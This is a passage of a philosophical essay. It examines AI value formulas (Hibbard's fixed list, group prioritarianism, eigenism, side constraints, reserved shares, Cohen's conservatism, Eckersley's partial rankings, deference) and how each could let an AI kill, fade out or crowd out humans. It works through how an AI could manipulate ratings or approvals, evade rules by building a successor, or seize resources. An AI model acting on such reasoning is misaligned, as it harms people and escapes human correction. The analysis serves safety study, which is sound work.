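Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a design that works this way. Hibbard, a computer scientist, would have an AI score a possible future by

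U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)] ÷ n

- The n people on the list are the humans alive when the AI makes its decision.
- uᵢ is the rating, between 0 and 1, that person i would give the future.
- f is a curve that rises ever more slowly, so raising a low rating adds more than raising a high one.

Nobody could rate all the futures that such an AI would consider, so the AI would build a detailed model of each person to produce the ratings. Each model would explore a simulation of a future before rating it. Hibbard compares this modeling to the way a long-married couple can finish each other's sentences. Models of parents would provide the ratings for small children.

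The ratings come from people as they are now, so the AI gains nothing by operating on their brains until everything pleases them. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI should learn to recognize happy faces and voices and treat them as its reward, and he later saw that this would allow that kind of manipulation. Keeping the list fixed also stops the AI from raising the average by adding people who are easily pleased. If eight billion people rate a future at 0.7, an AI could add 80 billion new people who are delighted with everything and rate it at 1. Setting f aside, the average over everyone would rise to 0.97, but the average over the people on the list would still be 0.7.

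This approach handles killing with replacement fairly well. Most people would give a very low rating to a future in which an AI kills them, and the new minds have no vote that could offset those ratings.

The list can't stay fixed, though, because it would never include anyone born later, and eventually everyone on it would be dead. People's values also change, and Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world to follow the prejudices of past centuries. His AI would therefore relearn people's values and update the list from time to time, perhaps at every step. It would be designed to make these updates whether or not they raised its current score, but it might still anticipate an update and try to influence the result.

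If the dead were dropped from the average, the AI could raise it by killing unhappy people. Suppose nine people rate a future at 0.8 and an unhappy man rates it at 0.1, for an average of 0.73. Killing him would raise the average to 0.8. Hibbard would keep him on the list with a score of 0, so that his death would lower the average to 0.72. But the AI would still kill him if that raised everyone else's rating to 0.82, because the average would then be 0.738. The curve f gives people with low ratings more weight, but with billions on the list, one death still barely lowers the AI's score. Hibbard also considered judging a future by its lowest rating alone. He preferred the average, partly because a dead person's 0 would then be the lowest rating whatever the AI did.

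Births raise the bigger problem of who may join. Hibbard suggests that the current members decide by consensus whom to count as human, and he wants them to include beings created in new ways who deserve a say. That is generous, and probably right if some digital minds are moral patients. But software is easy to copy. If the members admitted a digital mind and all its copies, a trillion copies would outnumber eight billion humans by 125 to 1. The AI would then work mainly for the copies and crowd out the humans, even though every member had agreed to admit the copies.

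Anyone who isn't on the list counts only if someone on it cares about them. An AI could let a digital mind suffer terribly if the people on the list didn't care. Hibbard acknowledges the danger of a tyranny of the majority, and mentions that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted for decades in another. He still thinks the general population is arguably more trustworthy than a set of written rules.

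He also admits that the design is very intrusive, because the AI has to know everyone's mind, and that no computer in this universe could evaluate his equations exactly. The AI would have to approximate them, and a small systematic error about what people want could affect everything it built.

### Group prioritarianism

Prioritarians give extra weight to badly off individuals. *Group prioritarianism* gives it to badly off groups, and ranks a future by

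O = g(W_h) + g(W_d)

where W_h is the total wellbeing of humans, W_d is the total wellbeing of digital minds, and g is a curve that rises ever more slowly. The formula resembles S, which rewarded variety in kinds of intelligence. As one group's total grows, another unit of wellbeing adds less there than it would in the smaller group.

Group prioritarianism also has some appeal outside AI. Suppose a city could either set up a reserve for the last 100 polar bears, each with a wellbeing of 5, or build a mall on their land that would give 1,000 people one extra unit of wellbeing each. The mall adds 1,000 units and the reserve 500. But if g is the square root and humans already have a billion units, the mall adds about 0.02 to the score and the reserve adds 22. The theory therefore favors the reserve without treating biodiversity as a separate value.

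Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources. If g is the square root, the AI gets the highest score by giving humans about 0.1% of all resources. If the factor is 10,000 instead, their share falls to about 0.01%. If g is the natural logarithm, humans get half however large the factor is, because the logarithm turns it into an added term that is the same for every division of resources.

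Someone would have to choose between these curves, and the human share depends almost entirely on that choice. With a square root, it is also unclear whether the human share of 0.1% would be enough. That fraction of a galaxy could support far more people than are alive today, but the same fraction of the resources that now support eight billion people would support only eight million. If the AI gave humans nothing, its score would be only about 0.05% lower than with the best division, so a small miscalculation could end humanity.

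Group totals also ignore which individuals have the wellbeing. If an AI painlessly killed a woman and created another human who would have as much wellbeing as she would have had in the rest of her life, W_h would be the same. An AI following this view might preserve humanity while treating every human as replaceable.

Another difficulty is whether to count past wellbeing. Counting it would explain why reparations can be owed to a group that has since caught up with its former oppressors. But then all of human history would count toward W_h, while the first digital minds would start near zero, so they would be the disadvantaged group, at least at first, and the AI would give them priority.

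The view also needs a rule for what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes the total view. Both of these favor replacement. One suggestion is to recognize a group when membership in it explains large differences in wellbeing. Humans and digital minds would pass this test, and people whose last names start with K would not. But an invented group such as "everyone exactly as well off as Bob" could also pass. A defender can answer that we should recognize only groups that it seems right to prioritize. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it would not help an AI that has to apply the definition, because it assumes the judgments that the definition is supposed to supply.

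Splitting a group can even raise the score. Suppose everyone belongs to a single group with 1,000 units of wellbeing. The score is the square root of that, 31.6. If somebody mistreats bald people just enough to make them a separate group, bald people might have 499 units and everyone else 500. The square roots of these add up to 44.7, so the mistreatment would raise the score even though it lowered total wellbeing.

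To prevent this, defenders of the view can say that populations containing different groups are incomparable. Creating a new group then never makes the world better, but oppressing bald people doesn't make it worse either. An AI could also replace each human with ten digital minds from a new group, and the result would not count as worse. Defenders can reply that we can't create groups at will, because we would have to treat each one completely differently in society. That may be true of people, but an AI that designs minds could give each new model a very different capacity for wellbeing, which would be enough to make it a new group by the suggested test.

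The priority for groups with small totals can also favor the wrong individuals. Suppose a society has a few very happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The enormous population has the larger total, so creating one more royal with a mediocre life might raise the score more than doubling everyone else's wellbeing. A defender could accept this, since a view that always favored the larger group might require humans to give everything to insects. Another option is to multiply each group's average good by a number that levels off as the group grows, but this brings back the problems of averages.

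### Eigenism

Eigenism, which weights each individual's wellbeing by connectedness to the agent, needs a way to measure that connectedness. Hendrycks imagines the agent's identity pattern, which includes its memories, values, relationships and roles, as a mosaic of informational tiles. If the tiles are independent, an individual's connectedness is

c = (1/H) × the sum of h/n over all tiles that the individual shares with the pattern

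where H is the amount of information in the whole pattern, h is the amount in one tile, and n is the number of individuals who carry that tile. Suppose a woman's pattern contains 100 bits. Only she has 60 of them, she shares 20 with her sister, and she shares the remaining 20, her language, with a billion people. Her own connectedness is then 0.7, her sister's is 0.1, and a stranger who speaks the language gets 0.0000000002.

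An AI that served hundreds of millions of people in the same general way would have almost no connectedness to any of them. Hendrycks calls such a system "a moral stranger with immense power" and says that if it destroyed you, it would lose nothing of itself. He proposes *identity engineering*, or giving each AI a long private history with particular people. The history has to stay private because the AI's tie to a person weakens if a million other systems learn the same things about her. Hendrycks expects AIs with such ties to defend their own companions, and through them humanity.

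The formula gives little support to this hope. The connectedness of everyone who carries the pattern adds up to 1, so the score is a kind of weighted average, and an average can rise when someone below it dies. Suppose 14% of an AI's pattern consists of memories that it shares with one woman, and the rest belongs to the AI alone. The AI has a wellbeing of 1,000 and she has 10. The shared memories count half toward each of them, so the AI's connectedness is 0.93 and hers is 0.07, for a score of 930.7. If she dies, the AI becomes the only carrier of those memories and the score rises to 1,000. Hendrycks could reply that the AI would still have reason to keep her alive, because parts of its pattern might exist only in her mind, or because she would carry the pattern on if its hardware failed. Neither reason would apply to an AI that kept backups and recorded her memories.

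A designer could instead have the AI serve the pattern of a whole human community. Hendrycks recommends this attitude for public officials. He argues that the mayor of Chicago would betray the city by selling its parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. He also shows that adding any number of barely happy strangers lowers a community's score, because they take some of the credit for common traits from happier members.

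That argument assumes the newcomers are less happy than the community. Suppose everyone in the community has a wellbeing of 10, so its score is 10. If digital minds with a wellbeing of 1,000 replaced them all and carried 2% of the community's pattern, the score would be 20. Minds trained on human books and conversations might well carry more than 2%.

In an appendix, Hendrycks offers a variant that treats the death of an irreplaceable person as an unlimited loss, and he calls the result "the mathematical shadow of an absolute right". The variant would protect people much better, but he considers it optional, and it works by behaving like a side constraint.

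Critics mostly object to similarity and redundancy as measures of what matters. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* describes two alien species with the same capacity for pleasure and pain, one of which has a more humanlike brain. Eigenism implies that we should care more about that species, although its pain is no worse. Because eigenism divides concern for a pattern among its copies, torturing ten billion copies of Bob could be less bad than causing one unique woman mild discomfort. If everyone were extremely miserable, adding many people who were slightly less miserable would count as an improvement, as it does on the average view.

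By Hendrycks's estimates of connectedness, a typical person should give herself roughly 900 billion times the weight she gives a foreign stranger. (The blog post gives 360 billion, which doesn't match the table in the paper.) A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion, points out that the family dog gets about 75% as much weight as all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks says the figures are only illustrative, and that a person still has good reason not to harm strangers because cruelty damages her standing with others and weakens norms she depends on. That reason is weaker for an AI powerful enough not to need anyone's approval.

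The example of the community shows that Eigenism would sometimes recommend replacing humans, although AI Frontiers claims that it doesn't and supporters might defend it on that basis. Another commenter in the same discussion doubts that an unwelcome conclusion refutes a theory, since impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they wouldn't have liked that either. The comparison is a fair warning against self-serving ethics. But freeing slaves stops harm to people, whereas killing with replacement harms people for the sake of others who don't exist yet.

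The table compares the four formulations on the three test cases, using the strong version of the person-affecting view and assuming that the digital minds have wellbeing.

| Formulation | Killing with replacement | Fading out | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | Not better, but in its consistent form not worse either | No objection if people alive now lose nothing | Can count as an improvement once the digital minds exist |
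| Fixed list | Worse, unless enough people on the list gain from it or approve | Depends on what the people on the list want | Blocked if they object, but likely once many digital minds join |
| Group prioritarianism | Can be better if it brings the groups closer to the best division | Usually worse, but a small human population may be enough | Recommended with a square root; equal shares with a logarithm |
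| Eigenism | Can be better if the new minds are much happier and carry enough of the pattern | Can be better on the same condition | Can be better on the same condition |

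## Limits on maximizing, reserved shares and open objectives

Changing whose good counts still leaves an AI free to do whatever scores best, and under each of those formulas that could sometimes mean replacing people. A designer who doesn't trust any formula with that freedom can forbid certain ways of raising the score, reserve resources for humans, or give extra weight to whatever already exists. She can also decline to give the AI a finished ranking of outcomes.

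### Rules against killing and coercion

The most familiar limit is a side constraint, which lets the AI raise the total without limit so long as it never kills or coerces anyone. As Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, rights are claims that individuals hold against the collective and that resist aggregation. A woman's right not to be killed doesn't weaken as more machines become available to use her resources. The constraint therefore forbids killing people and replacing them, however intelligent the replacements would be.

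It does much less about fading out and crowding out. As with Shiller's provisos, an AI that couldn't kill would still gain from every child who was never born. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans could also lose most of what they have through widely accepted principles of fairness, without anyone violating their rights. Suppose governments pay all eight billion people a basic income of $12,000 a year, and a trillion digital minds then become eligible. If the budget stays the same, everyone gets about $95 a year. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human would starve. If governments instead spent the money to sustain as much life as possible, they would give it to digital minds, because the money that supports a human for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Digital minds would also have 99% of the votes and could rewrite property law.

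Machines that feel nothing would probably have no moral claim to an income or a vote. But an AI maximizing total intelligence would have reason to get them both, or to outbid people for land. The designer could ban each of these methods, but the AI would then look for the best one she hadn't thought to ban.

Many philosophers don't treat such constraints as absolute. McMahan would allow killing in principle under extreme conditions, and many people think it right to kill one innocent person to save a million. Suppose an AI may kill someone only if T rises by more than a million times what the victim would have added. The 40-year-old woman in the earlier example would have added 400 points, so the gain has to exceed 400 million. Her resources are worth only about 20,000 points to the AI, so it leaves her alone. But if she sits on a planning board, and her vote would delay a billion machines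 of intelligence 10 by a year, killing her gains 10 billion points. A threshold like this protects people who only hold resources the AI could use, but not people with the power to block or delay its large projects.

An absolute ban has a different problem. Nearly everything a powerful AI does, from building a dam to running a hospital, has some chance of killing somebody, so an AI forbidden to take that chance could do almost nothing. Suppose the designer instead allows any action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. After a million actions at that limit, the chance that everyone is dead is about 63%. The designer would have to limit the total risk over everything the AI ever does, and rely on the AI's own estimates of that risk.

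The wording of a limit matters. If a designer tells the AI to minimize the number of killings in the world, it might lock everyone up to prevent murders. If she tells it only that it must not kill, it might build a second AI without that rule.

Training may not make a system follow even a well-worded rule. Gabriel discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. He expects such a system to be easier to align with a theory that maximizes something than with one based on rights. If developers subtract a million points for each killing, for example, the system will still kill whenever doing so gains it more than a million points. He finds methods that treat constraints separately from the reward more promising, but they require developers to specify every constraint in advance, and the trained system tends to respect them only approximately.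 Gabriel also doubted that the artificial agents of 2020 could grasp what a moral reason is. Today's language models discuss moral reasons fluently, so the harder part now is making sure they act on them.

Another way to restrain a maximizer is to give it a target it can reach. Gabriel mentions *satisficing*, which means aiming for enough of something instead of the most. An AI told to bring T up to a certain level would have no reason to take the last human farm after reaching that level, but it might take the farm before then if that were the quickest way to get there. Eckersley recounts Bostrom's worry that an AI told to make exactly one million paper clips might never be sure it had counted correctly, and might keep acquiring resources to check. Eckersley thinks designers could easily prevent this by rounding off the AI's estimate of its success or giving it a small penalty for every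 further action. That seems right for paper clips, since everyone can agree on how many is enough, but it is much less clear how much intelligence in the universe would be enough.

### A share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise about resources. They compare three policies:

- A gives all resources to humans.
- B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

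On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, C may be over 90% as good as A, because a civilization of digital minds could become so rich that a tiny part of its wealth would far exceed everything people have now. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 0.01% is 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people alive today.

People with very different moral views could therefore accept C. Suppose supporters of A and B would otherwise fight, and each side has an even chance of winning everything. Someone who cares about total wellbeing can expect about 50% of the best outcome from the fight and 99.99% from C. Someone who cares only about humans can expect 50% from the fight and 90% from C.

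C also appeals to people who are unsure which moral view is right, though Shulman and Bostrom admit that this depends on how those people handle their uncertainty. If someone multiplies the probability of each view by the value at stake under it, the enormous totals for digital minds may outweigh the case for reserving resources for humans, even if she thinks the total view is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that she should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

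A supporter of T could also accept C, since it would reserve only 0.01% of the total. An AI that followed T exactly would not accept C, so the designer would have to build in the reserved share as a constraint. She would also need to set a minimum amount for the early years, because if the AI started dividing resources while it was still on Earth, 0.01% of the land would be about the size of Connecticut.

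A share doesn't settle how the AI treats the people who live on it. The AI could kill seven billion people and give their part to the remaining billion, and humans would still have their 0.01%. The share therefore has to come with a ban on killing. The share helps against fading out if nobody else can claim it, because the AI then gains nothing when the human population shrinks. If unused stars went back to the AI, it would have a reason to want fewer humans. C allows crowding out almost by definition. People would keep a place where they could still make their own decisions, provided that the terms gave them control over it and not just an allowance.

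AI Frontiers objects that under C "humans get to live in a terrarium", and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. The first objection is less serious, because humans would have ten million stars. The second is more serious, because humans would depend on the goodwill of minds with 9,999 times as many resources. Both sides have reason to agree to C while neither knows who will win, but once the digital minds have won, the total view implies that they should take the humans' share too.

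Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the agreement would be harder to keep than to describe. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because northern white rhinos are nearly extinct. Even a very reliable commitment can fail over many generations. If each generation of digital minds had a one-in-a-thousand chance of abandoning the agreement for good, the commitment would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand generations, and software generations can be short.

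It may also seem wrong to design minds to consent to an arrangement that favors someone else. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's wishes in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has natural inclinations that the engineering would override, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that designers could make the preference mild and free of inner conflict. The reply is fairly convincing for minds whose lives would go well anyway.

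Limits on copying might make the reserved share more secure, because they would work before digital minds became a majority. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably require parents to put up money for each child's support, or would issue permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds wouldn't discriminate against them for being made of silicon. But humans can enforce such rules only while they still have enough power, so they would need to settle the terms before handing over most of the resources.

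### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to keep people that doesn't depend on how much they use or produce. He argued that we should be biased in favor of existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with better ones. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have made a more beautiful *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its material. Cohen would keep *David*. If we cared only about the amount of beauty in the world, we would be treating the statue as a mere container for beauty.

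Cohen distinguished two reasons for this bias. A thing can have *particular value* for being the specific valuable thing it is, as *David* does. It can also have *personal value* because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it. He applied both to humanity, arguing that we have reason to preserve human beings because they exhibit a certain form of value, and a further reason because "they are us".

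Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, puts the bias into a formula. A new thing y should replace an existing thing x only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y also stand for how valuable the two things are, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for already existing. If y is only slightly better than x, x stays. But the bias isn't absolute, so a good enough replacement still wins. To save the woman of 40 from the machines that could use her resources, Δ would have to be at least 19,600 points. Cohen never said how large it should be. In a passage that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honor the bias when it conflicts with other truths. A philosopher can leave that open, but a designer who puts the bias into a formula has to choose a number.

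Bader doubts that adding weight is the right approach at all. Cohen wanted to deny that people and things matter only for the value they contain, but giving them extra value is consistent with that view. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that others must respect. Applied to people, this would bring Cohen's view close to a side constraint.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may think they can explain the appeal of Cohen's cases without accepting his conclusion. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that they can count historical significance as a source of final value, which would make *David* worth more than *Eve*. This explains the statue case, but if an AI included historical value in its total, enough machines could still outweigh the statue.

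Cohen's argument could cover individual people, the species or both. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* notes that particular humans exist, not an abstract "humanity", so it is unclear how the argument extends to people who haven't been born. Bader reads Cohen as including future things that will exist whatever we do, but that excludes a grandchild whose birth depends on what the AI decides. On this reading, the bias opposes killing people and replacing them but gives little reason to oppose humanity gradually fading out.

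The bias would oppose humanity's fading out if the species is itself worth keeping. Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) considers the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* contrasts this with the idea that extinction would be bad because it would prevent so many happy lives. Happy machines could make up for those missing lives, but not for the loss of humanity. However, protecting only the species would let an AI kill most people and keep a few thousand, so a designer would need to protect individuals as well.

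The view can also be applied to crowding out, which most of the formulas discussed so far handle poorly. One of Cohen's examples was All Souls College in Oxford. If a college can be worth preserving, so can a parliament, a language or a self-governing town, and an AI could destroy any of these without killing anyone.

But people also have institutions that they should be glad to lose. According to *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Cohen held that justice always outweighs the bias, so he would not have protected slavery just because it was old. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) suggests that we have reason to preserve something only if it is worth caring about for its own sake. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but it isn't worth caring about, so it gets no protection. That is surely right, but the AI would have to know which things are worth caring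 about before it could apply the rule.

Bader asks whether existing bad things should also get extra weight, so that they count as worse than they otherwise would. Suppose they count as 2 points worse. An existing arrangement at −10 then counts as −12, so replacing it with one at −11 looks like an improvement. Once the new arrangement exists, it counts as −13, and replacing it with one at −12 looks like another improvement. An AI could keep making the world worse in this way while counting every step as progress. The designer can avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but Bader says Cohen never explained why it should be limited to them.

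An AI could keep humanity without keeping it exactly as it is. Cohen accepted that All Souls could change and still be the same college, and over the centuries it has acquired plumbing and electricity. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* argues that drugs to extend life could likewise conserve something valuable. But Cohen said he wouldn't want to eliminate all of our bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what we are. If an AI shared that view, people who wanted to be rid of their envy would need the right to overrule it.

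A bias toward existing valuable things can also end up protecting whatever replaces them. Nebel imagines that All Souls becomes a Christian rock record label. Cohen would presumably want to change it back, but his principle now gives some reason to preserve the record label. Similarly, after a takeover in which machines replaced most of humanity, the machines would be the existing valuable things, and the bias would count against restoring the human world. Nebel prefers to base conservatism on what is good for the thing that might be preserved. Staying alive is good for a person who exists, while a replacement that never comes into existence misses nothing. This is close to a person-affecting view, and it likewise gives little protection to people who don't exist yet.

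Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve the things we are attached to because losing them is painful. That is a good reason for people to be careful with each other's belongings, but it is weaker protection against an AI that could remove the attachment or kill everyone who had it at the same moment.

*Why I am not a successionist* appeals more directly to attachment. It describes a preference for one's own kind, and a refusal to let family members be killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their places. A machine has no reason to share this preference unless somebody gives it one. But the people who decide what to build do have it, and they don't need a theory of value to act on it, just as parents don't have to prove that their children are the best available before refusing to exchange them.

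### Doing without one exact ranking

Eckersley thinks high-stakes systems shouldn't rank every outcome against every other, and he offers two alternatives. He is responding to the impossibility theorems, which set out conditions that no complete ranking can meet all at once. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build a powerful system by rejecting one particular condition while people still disagree about which to reject.

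The first alternative is a *partial ranking*, in which the system can rank one future above another, rank them equally, or leave them unranked because it can't compare them. The second is for the system to assign a probability to each future being the better one, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other.

Eckersley also proves how much uncertainty the system needs. In the simplest theorem, four conditions produce a cycle of populations, each at least as good as the one before and one of them strictly better. At least one of these four steps must be wrong in any consistent ranking. If the system spreads its confidence over several rankings, the chances that each step is wrong must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one step must have a 25% chance or more of being wrong. If the system uses partial rankings, it must leave at least two steps uncertain, because any three steps together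 settle the remaining comparison.

A system that can't compare two futures still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, looking for a clearly better option and choosing at random. Choosing at random is a poor way to decide whether humanity should exist. If the system can assign probabilities to which option is better, he suggests that it could act only when its preferred option leads by some margin and otherwise ask for supervision. If the margin were 50 percentage points, a system that was 70% sure it should replace humanity would have to ask first, because 70 exceeds 30 by only 40.

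He expects such uncertainty to make AI less domineering. Someone who is completely sure how events should unfold has a reason to remove anyone who might interfere, and he notes that totalitarian movements have often rested on claims of moral certainty. He conjectures that powerful agents will try to disempower others in nearly all cases if they are certain of their objectives and those objectives are open-ended and always favor more. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are uncertain about their objectives won't do this unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives.

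The first conjecture fits T very well. The second is more doubtful, because an AI can be unsure which objective is right even when the same action is best under all of them. Suppose it is undecided between total intelligence, total wellbeing and average wellbeing. If it can create super-beneficiaries, a world without humans scores higher on all three, so its uncertainty doesn't protect humans. It might also take control first and choose an objective later, since resources are useful for almost any objective.

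Uncertainty helps only if some of the candidate rankings protect people and the AI can't override those rankings. For example, the AI must not average the rankings' scores weighted by probability, because that would give it one exact ranking again, and T's huge scores would dominate even if T had a probability of 1%.

Used carefully, Eckersley's proposal could prevent killing with replacement, because the AI would find the two futures hard to compare and would ask before acting. The protection comes from the requirement to ask, since a future that is "not comparable" to another is also "not worse" than it. If humanity is fading out on its own, a system that does nothing by default won't stop it. Crowding out could get past the rule in small steps, with each new data center looking like a clear improvement. Eckersley warns that people can also make a series of decisions that leads to a bad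 outcome, so human supervisors might approve every step.

### Leaving the objective open

Designers could tell the AI how to find an objective instead of choosing one themselves, an approach called *indirect specification*. Yudkowsky proposed a well-known version in 2004, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Proponents hope the AI would avoid its designers' mistakes by inferring what they meant.

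Gabriel describes several ways a machine might learn values instead of receiving them as a formula. It could imitate a moral expert, or infer from large amounts of data what people are trying to achieve. Developers could also put many artificial agents in a simulated society and keep the ones that behave best. All of these methods still require moral judgment, because someone has to choose the expert, decide whether the data should include the behavior of sociopaths, and judge which agents behaved best. An AI also can't learn what people ought to do just by observing what they do, because people can be wrong.

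Eckersley adds that learning doesn't let a system escape the limits set by the impossibility theorems, because any complete ranking it ends up with violates one of their conditions, whether or not the ranking was learned. A system that learns only from people alive now may also ignore the interests of later generations, which Eckersley calls a dictatorship of the present.

Gabriel aims to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. He thinks this is a better goal than identifying the one true morality and putting it into machines. T would have trouble passing this test, because parents would have to endorse a principle under which a baby's pain counts for nothing and a slightly more efficient machine can replace the baby.

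Much depends on whether the AI predicts what people would endorse or asks them. An AI that predicts might conclude that people who had thought for a thousand years would agree with Shiller that humanity should make way for better minds. It could then begin phasing out people who had never agreed to this. The prediction might be correct, but people alive now couldn't check it, so they couldn't tell a mistake from a conclusion they hadn't yet reached themselves.

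Deference is safer. The AI advises, people decide, and they can correct it or switch it off. Killing with replacement would need the consent of the people who would be killed, and fading out could happen only if each generation chose it. Deference also deals with crowding out more directly than the other options, because it leaves the decisions with humans. But this also limits how fast the AI can act, and some people will think the added safety isn't worth the lost speed.

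It has weaknesses of its own. An AI that wanted a particular answer could shape the question or the people answering it, so it must not gain anything from their approval. People may also stop checking. Eckersley worries about decision-support tools that their users don't question enough, and a committee that approves a thousand proposals a day can barely consider each one. Finally, an AI that defers to a small group makes that group very powerful, so human control is reassuring only if it extends beyond a few people at one company.

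### Whether humans can stay in charge

Musk would reply that none of this is realistic, because humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Mowshowitz credits him for admitting this, but points out that Musk still plans to build such a system.

Musk is probably right that people couldn't force a much more intelligent AI to obey, but an AI that had learned to accept correction would let people overrule it even if it could prevent them. Musk thinks that people can try to give AI the right values, and willingness to accept correction could be one of them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably instil either this willingness or the desire to spread intelligence. If developers can instil only one, willingness to accept correction is the better choice, because it gives them a chance to fix their other mistakes.

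Musk also assumes that the AI will exist. The AI safety advocate Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to the idea that people's only hope is for AI to find them worthy of "coming along for the ride". He says they can instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. He grants that a ban isn't the default outcome, but says citizens can contact their representatives and argue for it in public, and he sees no better option.

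A ban would be hard to negotiate and perhaps harder to enforce, since governments would have to detect secret projects and agree on what counts as superintelligent. It might also only delay the problem, but even a delay would be valuable if it gave researchers time to learn how to make deference reliable. And the trend Musk describes consists largely of decisions by a few companies, one of which he runs, so he can't treat the outcome as inevitable while helping to bring it about.

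His pessimism about control is also a reason to avoid T. Someone who believes nobody could correct a superintelligent AI has an especially strong reason not to build one while the definition of intelligence, the treatment of copies and the exceptions for humans are still unsettled.
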